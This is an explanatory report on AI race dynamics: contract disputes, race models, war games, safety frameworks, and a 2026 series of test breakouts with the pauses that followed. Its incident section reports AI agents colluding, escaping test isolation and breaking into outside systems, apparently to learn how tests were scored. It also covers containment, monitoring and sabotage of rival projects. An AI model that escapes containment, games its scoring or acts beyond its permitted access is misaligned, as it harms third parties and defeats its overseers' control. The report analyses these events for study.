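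Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a loss of $2 billion would be ten times the agreement's maximum value. The estimate is Anthropic's own, and it assumed broader measures than the exclusion now in force. Still, a company can much more easily afford to give up one contract on principle than to lose its business with every military contractor. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between obeying and risking a designation.

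The safeguard that Anthropic was defending was weak in practice because the company could not see whether the Pentagon was keeping its promise. It might still have given a military lawyer a written reason to stop a surveillance project, and Anthropic a reason to withhold its next model if a breach became public. But it covered only one company's products. As with Maven, a government refused by one supplier can turn to another, so a law passed by Congress would protect people far better than one company's contract.

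The Pentagon could have gotten what it needed without destroying this safeguard. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the military to another supplier. If the Pentagon had accepted, it would have had models on its own terms, and other companies would have learned that they would lose only the contract if they refused.

### What the other companies accepted

xAI agreed to "all lawful use" of its models on classified systems a few days before Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Hegseth's announcement and published parts of the text. Google followed in April, according to the news site The Information, which described the contract's terms.

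| Company | What the Pentagon may do | Limits that reportedly remain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No mass surveillance of Americans, control of autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose | Not intended for mass surveillance at home, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight |
| xAI | All lawful uses | None made public |

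The wording of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon is weaker, although its limits sound broader than Anthropic's. The contract bars the Pentagon from letting the model direct autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the Pentagon could not loosen this limit by rewriting its policy, because the contract refers to the rules that existed when OpenAI signed it. After public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause against deliberately using the model for surveillance of Americans.

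OpenAI also relies on technical controls. Its models run in data centres, not on weapons, and it says it keeps its own safety filters and has security-cleared staff involved. This is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. A filter can block a request in the middle of an operation, which a contract clause cannot do. If the Pentagon's main fear was a model that stops working at the wrong moment, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it more. Perhaps it trusted OpenAI more, or expected the filters to block very little. Amodei took the second view in a message to his employees, calling the safety layer "safety theater", though OpenAI had just won the business his company was losing.

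Google's reported limits are even weaker. The contract states what the model is "not intended for", but it gives Google no veto over lawful decisions and requires the company to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Google, which dropped its weapons pledge in 2025, therefore has little power to enforce the limits.

### How far one dispute can be a guide

Fear of a designation is unlikely to explain most of these concessions, given their timing. OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy in January 2024, Google dropped its pledge in February 2025, and xAI signed before the government had punished anybody. Only Google's classified contract came well after the designation, which Lin had partly suspended by then. Competition for a large customer better explains the general trend, and Hegseth's directive then set the terms that every company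 had to meet.

The threat may matter more from now on. In a brief supporting Anthropic, Industry Trade Associations (2026) told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment. Employees of OpenAI and Google also supported Anthropic in their personal capacities. These statements are evidence of worry, but the associations represent contractors, who have an interest in limiting the Pentagon's power over them. Better evidence would be a company that wanted a restriction and gave it up because of what happened to Anthropic.

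Court records are unlikely to show a company quietly dropping a restriction or persuading the Pentagon to accept one, because the company has no reason to sue in either case. Lawsuits therefore show the rare negotiation that collapsed. Anthropic was also unusual in having made safety part of its public identity and in having enough commercial customers to keep growing while it fought the government. A start-up that depends on defence contracts would find it much harder to refuse.

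The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon did not involve offensive hacking, the use most closely connected with cyberwarfare. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon already allowed it, and a contract for all lawful uses would normally cover it too.

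## Mathematical models and war games of a technology race

Contract disputes show what companies conceded to one customer, but not whether they would be more careful without rivals. Researchers can't observe the same companies without competition, so they build mathematical models of the race or ask people to play it as a game. The models show how a race could make everyone less safe, and some also describe races in which rivals hold back. Which kind of race is under way depends on facts that researchers assume in the models rather than measure.

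### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model that many later ones build on. Several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

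A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ (delta) and chooses safety s. The follower can win only by giving up enough safety to close the gap, so its own safety has to be just below s − Δ. It has two options:

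- **Overtake:** the follower wins and avoids disaster with a probability of almost s − Δ, so this is worth almost s − Δ.
- **Stay behind:** the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the follower.

Overtaking pays if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level that does not tempt the follower:

s = min(1, Δ/e)

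With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the lead stays the same but enmity is 0.4, the leader chooses 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. If the leader tried 0.6 in this second case, the follower could win with a level of almost 0.4, which is better than the 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6) it would expect from staying behind. Once enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can choose complete safety without being overtaken.

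The follower never builds anything in this example, but its readiness to cut corners makes the leader cut them too. Halving enmity helps as much as doubling the lead. Nobody knows how to measure a real team's capability or enmity on these scales, so the percentages are not forecasts.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ (mu). A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. With µ at 2 and enmity at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

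| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The top row shows why extra teams increase the danger. Suppose every team starts with complete safety and one of them gives up 0.01 of it. Its chance of winning rises by 0.005, but the risk of disaster also rises by 0.01 in the cases where it would have won anyway. With two teams, those are half of all cases, so the team loses 0.005, which cancels its gain. With five teams, they are only a fifth of cases, so the loss falls to 0.002 and the team benefits from reducing safety.

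Armstrong and colleagues conclude that teams would be safest knowing nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close behind, even if both are strong.

Both results have exceptions. With µ and enmity both at 0.5, two teams face a 78% risk if each knows only its own capability and 67% if everything is public. Adding teams can also lower the risk. With µ at 5, enmity at 0.5 and private information, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

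### Adding luck

In the 2013 model, the slightest advantage guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. They call the importance of a lead "decisiveness", m, and the chance that the team with the higher score wins is:

1 / (1 + exp(−m × difference in scores))

If the difference is 0.2, that team wins 55% of the time when m is 1 and 88% of the time when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the leader's choice returns to min(1, Δ/e).

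More decisive races are usually more dangerous, since cutting corners raises the chance of winning by more. Luck can also reverse the finding about public information. In one example, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public information is safer than private information until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous after that. When information is public, some rivals learn that they are too far apart to bother competing, and others learn that they are nearly level. Learning of a wide gap has a calming effect, which is stronger when a small advantage is unlikely to settle the race.

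Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The United States could not check his claim, believed it was far behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case fits the model's prediction for a weak team with poor information, but it is not much of a test because the researchers picked cases to illustrate their results. Also, the main danger of that race was a war fought with the missiles, more than an accident caused by building them carelessly.

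The effect of a larger lead also differs between models. In the 2013 model, a larger lead never increases the danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models rivals over time and when a state will use a technology before learning to make it safe. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the results, a larger gap lowers the risk between mild rivals but raises it between bitter ones. Helping a friendly country stay ahead could therefore make a hostile one more reckless.

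In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager propose that the leader in a technology race share some of its other discoveries in return for the laggard's agreement not to pursue the dangerous technology. Such a pact can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer because both sides lose by breaking it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works partly this way, since it offers help with civilian nuclear technology to states that give up nuclear weapons.

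### Companies that can stop

The 2013 model also allows only one decision, so nobody can slow down and see whether a rival does the same. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can stop at any time but can't restart. If another step of development would raise a company's future profits by 2% but carries a 3% chance of destroying both companies, each would prefer to stop, provided the other stops too. If each can see immediately when the other has stopped, both will stop before the risk grows much higher.

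If the news travels slowly, both may race until a disaster happens. The same can happen if each company suspects that the other would never stop, whatever the danger. Openness generally helps here, the opposite of the 2013 result, because companies can respond to what they see. But when trust is moderate, slightly faster news can do harm because each company may wait for the other to stop first.

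*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only when the leading company gets ahead of that research. Suppose both companies' profits would grow by 10% a year if they raced and by 6% if they kept pace with safety research. Keeping pace is then better for both if racing carries a constant disaster risk above the difference, 4% a year. But each company also wants to take profits from the other, so racing can remain a stable outcome above that level and stops being one only when the risk is higher still.

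In this mathematical model, a delay between building an AI system and releasing it makes restraint harder, because a company can build up a large lead before its rival notices. This is a realistic concern for companies that use their best systems in-house first.

The number of companies also matters. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, assume that each company divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of companies, they all race even though each expects success to leave it worse off. This supports merging projects, but a merger would also leave more power with one company, which the model doesn't take into account.

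### Do the assumptions fit?

Work on safety does not always slow a team down. In the Swedish test of network defenders, practice with false alarms made an agent far less disruptive, so the more careful training also produced a better agent. For an army that wants an attack agent to disable one server and leave a hospital's alone, control is part of performance. But human review and long tests do take time.

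Customers may also punish carelessness. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams that follow safety rules pay more and develop more slowly. A follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), adds a chance that customers will discover a team's carelessness and refuse its product. Suppose two teams share a market worth 100 in proportion to their speed, with no prize for finishing first. Precautions cost 5, and skipping them makes a team 1.5 times as fast. Against a careful rival, a team earns 60 if it is careless and 45 if it is careful. If customers discover carelessness more than 25% of the time, the careless team earns less on average. The threat is weaker for secret military software, because few outsiders could discover the problem.

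Speed can hurt safety even when precautions require no sacrifice. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if companies replace their models twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use each generation for safety research, and will probably have made less progress when the next one arrives.

The assumption of a single winner fits cyber operations badly. An exploit is valuable only until somebody patches the flaw, and then the search starts again. The best open-weight models are also only months behind the leading closed ones. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) reports the objection that no particular moment would count as winning, because capabilities will keep improving, and replies that sole control of human-level AI could still be an enormous advantage. That may be true, but it concerns a possible future AI and doesn't make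 today's competition over hacking tools winner-takes-all.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race in which the winner's advantage can range from nothing to everything. A government can pause, which is completely safe, or race and accept a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the winner gains little, racing is not worth the risk, and self-interest alone could lead rival states to accept a moratorium. Leaders who wrongly believe that winning would bring a decisive advantage might still race, so their beliefs could matter more than the actual advantage.

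Rivals know some of each other's capabilities. Companies publish test scores for the AI models they release, but in-house models and intelligence agencies' tools remain largely secret. Competition probably increases this secrecy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that it does, and that this makes public debate about the risks harder. Spies can fill some of the gaps, but whether this would help depends on the mathematical model used. In the 2013 model, a spy's discovery that two projects are level might make both sides more reckless. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies need confirmation that a rival has really stopped, which a spy might provide.

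The models also tend to assume that a disaster hurts everyone, including whoever caused it, but a runaway cyberweapon such as NotPetya may do much of its damage to bystanders. A state that expects to escape the worst of an accident has less reason to be careful than the teams in the 2013 model.

### Sabotage as a move in the race

The 2013 model leaves out the option of attacking a rival's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of such attacks already restrains the strongest powers. (Eric Schmidt had earlier chaired the national commission on AI.) If one state tried to dominate the world with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

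A state would escalate its attacks in steps, starting with spying, then secretly tampering with a rival's training data or making its chips fail more often. Next it would move to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then to missiles, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to improve their cyberattacks so that they won't need the missiles. Holding back a rival's AI research is thus another cyberwarfare motive for governments to fund attack software.

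The formula from the 2013 model suggests a problem. Suppose the follower's sabotage reduces the leader's advantage but does not stop the project:

| Lead after sabotage | Disaster risk, enmity 1 | Disaster risk, enmity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (no damage) | 80% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 75% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

Partial sabotage narrows the gap between the rivals and makes both more desperate. For MAIM to reduce the risk, an attack must stop the project, or the threat of one must deter the leader from starting it.

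*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that stable deterrence would require each side to see what the other is doing and be able to sabotage it. The precedents it lists include US and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied sabotage of Germany's during the Second World War. These show that states are willing to sabotage dangerous research, but both were attacks on a programme already under way, not standoffs in which two equally vulnerable powers held back.

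Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often go wrong unpredictably, which makes covert sabotage hard to recognize. A government that doesn't recognize it has no reason to feel deterred. A government may also mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage and retaliate against a country that did nothing. The proposal therefore calls for clear warnings about what would provoke each kind of attack, and for inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could check a project without revealing its secrets. Those inspections would need much of the cooperation that MAIM is supposed to make unnecessary.

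Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that sabotage could escalate into military conflict, and that the balance would become unstable if projects could resist cyberattacks. AI may make projects that resistant, since companies already use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. A state that could no longer hack a rival's data centre would have to choose between accepting the project and bombing it. Hendrycks and colleagues answer the second objection by arguing that insiders, missiles and threats against other targets would still work, and that moving the largest data centres underground would take years longer and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. These arguments don't address the risk of escalation into war.

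### What people do when they play

Models assume that players calculate their interests correctly, but experiments can show what people actually choose. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied the race, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each extra round had a 20% chance of being the last.

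The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but participants' choices did not differ significantly between maximum risks of 60% and 90%. Their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. People were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. These findings support the idea that rivals drive each other to take risks, but they came from searching the data after the planned tests had failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risks, unlike the shared disasters in most of the models.

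Role-play exercises add spying, diplomacy and sabotage. The best-documented is Intelligence Rising, which three of its designers describe in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024). They ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, usually with 8 to 12 players. Four teams represented the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. On each turn, a team chose up to two policies and divided its research effort among possible technologies. It could keep its moves secret. The facilitator decided the outcomes, sometimes by rolling dice, as they did to determine whether the most advanced AI was safe.

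Some patterns kept returning:

- Teams spied on each other widely, and stealing models or research secrets was among the most common events in all the games.
- In "quite a few" games, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from deploying its most advanced AI.
- Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop that AI jointly, and teams often broke the agreements secretly.
- No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of an immediate safety concern, although the facilitator almost always offered the choice.

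In war games, secret build-ups of cyber power sometimes caused more instability than ordinary military build-ups, which other teams could see. Games often ended better when players agreed to pause before reaching the most advanced AI. These pauses came before anyone had a finished system and was about to win.

These results are weak evidence about what governments would do. Most players were not officials, and their decisions had no real consequences. Many already worked on AI or were training to do so, and five games took place at conferences of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common. The designers built the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. Its rules let companies race ahead unless governments intervened, and some winning conditions rewarded finishing first. A team on its last turn had no later turns to protect, so it may have refused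 to delay more because of the rules than because of the situation the game depicted.

Facilitators also completed reports for only 17 of the 43 games, and the paper gives few exact counts of how often each outcome occurred. The three facilitators discussed their experiences with each other during those years and then wrote up their own impressions, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Running the same game more times would not fix this, because the rules would still favour the same outcomes. Such games are better for finding moves that planners have overlooked than for estimating how likely anyone is to make them.

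## Company safety policies and accidents under competition

AI companies publish rules on how careful they will be with dangerous models. Since April 2025, OpenAI has allowed itself to relax its rules if a rival is less careful. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause, citing competition. AI agents from four companies later broke into outside systems during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have since slowed some of their training, but only by weeks.

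### OpenAI's clause about rivals

A safety framework sets out which safeguards a company needs before it develops or releases more dangerous models. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025) introduced the second version of the company's framework, which has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make known kinds of severe harm easier and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could make new kinds of severe harm possible and also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI applies these thresholds in three areas, including cybersecurity.

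OpenAI said that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The last condition sets a minimum that depends on the rival's safeguards. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI's at 8, and a rival released a similar model at 3, OpenAI could lower its own to 4. Any other company with the same clause could do the same, so the least careful company able to build such a model would set the standard for the rest.

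The condition about overall risk depends on how much difference one company makes. If criminals can already get a good hacking tool from a rival, OpenAI adds little danger by loosening its own filters. That argument is reasonable for misuse but doesn't apply to accidents, because an agent that escapes from one of OpenAI's tests does additional damage whatever a rival has released.

The clause drew criticism at the time (Fortune, 2025), but OpenAI's later conduct is some evidence that it did not intend to use the clause at the first opportunity. OpenAI arguably had grounds to do so by mid-September 2026, because Z.ai had released the weights of GLM-5.3, whose safeguards Anthropic's researchers easily bypassed. The changes OpenAI announced that autumn instead made its rules stricter.

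### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023. It sorted models into safety levels, and Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that each level of capability came with safeguards meant to keep the risk acceptable. In a passage PC Gamer quoted, the policy also required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that promise.

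Anthropic (2026) said the new version of its safety policy was based on more than two years' experience and would make its decisions more transparent. The company was blunter in a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, where it cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

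Anthropic's admission that competition led it to drop a safety promise is unusually direct evidence of competition's effect, but it also conveniently puts some of the blame on others. The company may instead have dropped the promise because its models were getting close to the point where keeping it would cost a lot of money. These explanations are hard to separate, since pausing development costs a company much more when its rivals continue.

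Anthropic published the policy on the same day that Hegseth gave the company his ultimatum about military use of Claude. The timing may be a coincidence, since the promise concerned when Anthropic would train and release models, not what customers could do with them, and Anthropic rejected Hegseth's demand two days later. Anthropic's stated reasons for the policy were about other companies, not China, whereas Google had cited competition between countries when it dropped its pledge against weapons.

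Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) relies on recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety work and published risk reports, and provides for outside review. It also has an appendix of commitments related to competitors, which remained in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), dated July 8. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now decide by arguments it found reasonable. Mowshowitz still preferred an open retreat to quietly breaking the promise later.

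In one of its risk reports, Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, which means acting against their developers' intentions. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such damage. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

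METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version suggested to METR that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

OpenAI had similarly written in its 2025 framework that it had so far been confident its models were safe to release because of their limitations. That kind of safety disappears as models improve, and both companies are working hard to improve them. Outside review revealed a weakness that readers of the public report could not have found. But METR can only criticise a report, whereas the old policy was supposed to stop training when safeguards fell behind.

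### Four companies' agents leave their tests

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. It called this an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. Three other companies soon reported break-ins of their own:

| Company | When it became public | Outside systems entered |
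|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | July 30 to September 9 | Real systems in four separate incidents |
| Meta | August | One company |
| Google | September | Three companies |

CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) describes the Meta case, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) describes the Google case. Meta and Google both confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems.

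OpenAI's accident is the best documented. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI & Hugging Face probe AI cyber security incident* that the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, and that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards against high-risk cyber activity for the test. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and also compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

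METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been in contact with one another and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* counts about 17,600 recovered actions over roughly four and a half days, or about 160 an hour.

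Anthropic's four incidents had a simpler cause, a configuration mistake that connected its models to the internet when the company had told them they were in a simulation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic still judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

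In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during tests and internal work. Anthropic called the impact minimal in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), but it suspended live internet access for all its internal tests.

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, praised OpenAI's cooperation and said that no company working in secret would solve AI safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the damage was small but thought that more capable agents, equally misaligned, could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might take over much of the internet with a lasting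 botnet. Amodei sells competing models, but he also admitted that less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, which a company trying only to embarrass a rival would probably not have volunteered.

### Why testing for attack skill is dangerous

Before anyone else uses a model, its developer needs to know how well it can hack. With its normal safeguards on, the model might refuse many of the test tasks, and the developer would learn little about what someone could do after stealing the model or bypassing the safeguards. Testers therefore turn off some of the safeguards just when they are asking the model to attack something.

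Companies have to build the test environment before they know how capable the model is. The skills an agent uses to solve the exercise may also let it escape the environment. Tests of earlier models are poor evidence that a new model will stay inside, because it may be the first one capable of escaping.

An agent tested on realistic copies of company networks may mistake a real company's network for another copy and attack it if an error gives the agent access to outside networks. Developers could train their models to be more suspicious, but a suspicious model might hold back in a simulation, and developers would then underestimate its ability.

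A small risk per agent also becomes a large overall risk when a test runs many agents. If each of 1,200 agents has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving its test environment, the chance that at least one gets out is about 70%. Agents that share what they find, as OpenAI's did, are not independent, and one agent's success can let many others follow.

Developers could avoid these accidents by not testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, but then they would release models without knowing what hackers could do with them. Running the tests on machines with no route to the internet is safer. That takes more engineering and computing power, and a company competing with others has reason to save both.

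There is little direct evidence that competition led any of the four companies to take weaker precautions. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered every training run and every use of a model with tools. It now estimates that monitoring requires extra computing equal to about 20% of the computing being monitored. Competition could explain why OpenAI had not committed those resources earlier, but so could a failure to expect the problem. Similar accidents at four companies suggest that precautions were too weak across the industry, which is consistent with either explanation.

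### OpenAI's pauses

Four slowdowns followed the Hugging Face accident:

| Company | What it slowed or stopped | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Parts of work on its Astra model | From August 7, "several weeks" | Possible Critical cyber capability |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced August 18 | Hugging Face accident and Astra |
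| OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | A research model gained limited internet access |
| Anthropic | Start of training for its next model | At least six weeks, November to January | Higher standard of safety |

OpenAI's framework required the Astra slowdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold, and under the 2025 rules such a model needs stronger safeguards while it is still in development. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* later concluded that the model had reached the threshold, the first to do so.

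So a voluntary rule did affect a company during a race, but the effect was limited. OpenAI had launched Astra by September 11, within five weeks of the announcement. An internal safety group advises on whether safeguards are sufficient, but the company's leadership makes the final decision.

OpenAI also changed how it trains and tests its models in August, requiring stronger isolation for code that the models write and more barriers between risky work and the internet. Its monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. At the average pace of the Hugging Face attack, agents could take about 160 actions in the combined hour.

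By November the rules were stricter. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes frontier training without live internet access, in containment that OpenAI's strongest models continually test. It also describes a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. That limit doesn't include the time needed to notice a problem, which still matters more. Models also need a review before they move from research to staff use, and another before release.

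OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposes that developers write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear power use. OpenAI admits it can't yet make them as rigorous as those industries do.

Accidents best explain most of this. OpenAI stopped some risky work immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, and its new controls address the weaknesses that the accident exposed. The race models predict that close rivals will take fewer safety precautions, but OpenAI took more, at what it called "great cost". The models also allow for companies that slow down when the danger becomes clear, so OpenAI's response does not refute them in general.

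Lawsuits are a weaker explanation for the August changes, because California did not sue OpenAI until November 16 (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI's lawyers may have expected such a suit in July, but nobody outside the company can tell how much that mattered. The November account of OpenAI's controls appeared two days after the suit, which could have affected its timing, although most of the work behind it had clearly started earlier.

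In May, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. This document made some of OpenAI's rules easier for regulators to examine, but those rules were still based on the company's Preparedness Framework.

Public pressure probably had more effect on what OpenAI disclosed than on its first pauses. In late July, researchers and executives across the industry were pressing the company to share what it had learned (Fortune, 2026). Former researchers' warnings and staff resignations had also drawn attention by September, when chief executive Sam Altman told employees that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, mentions another possible motive, which is that less training would leave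 more chips for customers. Astra was so popular that OpenAI was short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. The shortage might have made the September pause easier to accept, but it doesn't explain the August pause, which came before it.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier Claude model to gain time to protect its model weights from theft and improve alignment. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that, as an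 experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models.

Amodei wrote that the delay was not a response to any incident. But the Hugging Face accident probably contributed indirectly, because in September he had given it as one of two reasons for the whole industry to slow down, the other being AI's growing ability to build better AI. METR's criticism, published six weeks before the announcement, might also have contributed, since it listed alignment among the weaknesses.

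*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage that calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. These companies are also rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic led its American rivals by three months, the delay could erase almost half that lead. It would erase between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over China. The delay is therefore a bigger sacrifice in commercial competition than in competition between states.

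The six-week pause is much less effective at buying time for the world. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 6% of the six weeks. That is plausible because Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research and its rivals can keep training, so even a costly pause by one company may do little for everyone else.

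Some readers suspected that Anthropic was sacrificing nothing. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would be using its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would probably lead to a whistleblower. Anthropic had also gone public less than two weeks earlier, so it now has shareholders who could sue over a false statement. These are reasons to believe the delay is real, but they don't show how much Anthropic is sacrificing.

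In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected after the September essay that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and that the industry should not police itself. Amodei agrees that voluntary action is not enough and wants laws requiring risk assessments, outside audits and limits on the speed of development. A company in the lead could benefit from limits that also slow its rivals, which is a good reason for somebody else to write the rules but does not justify rejecting them altogether.

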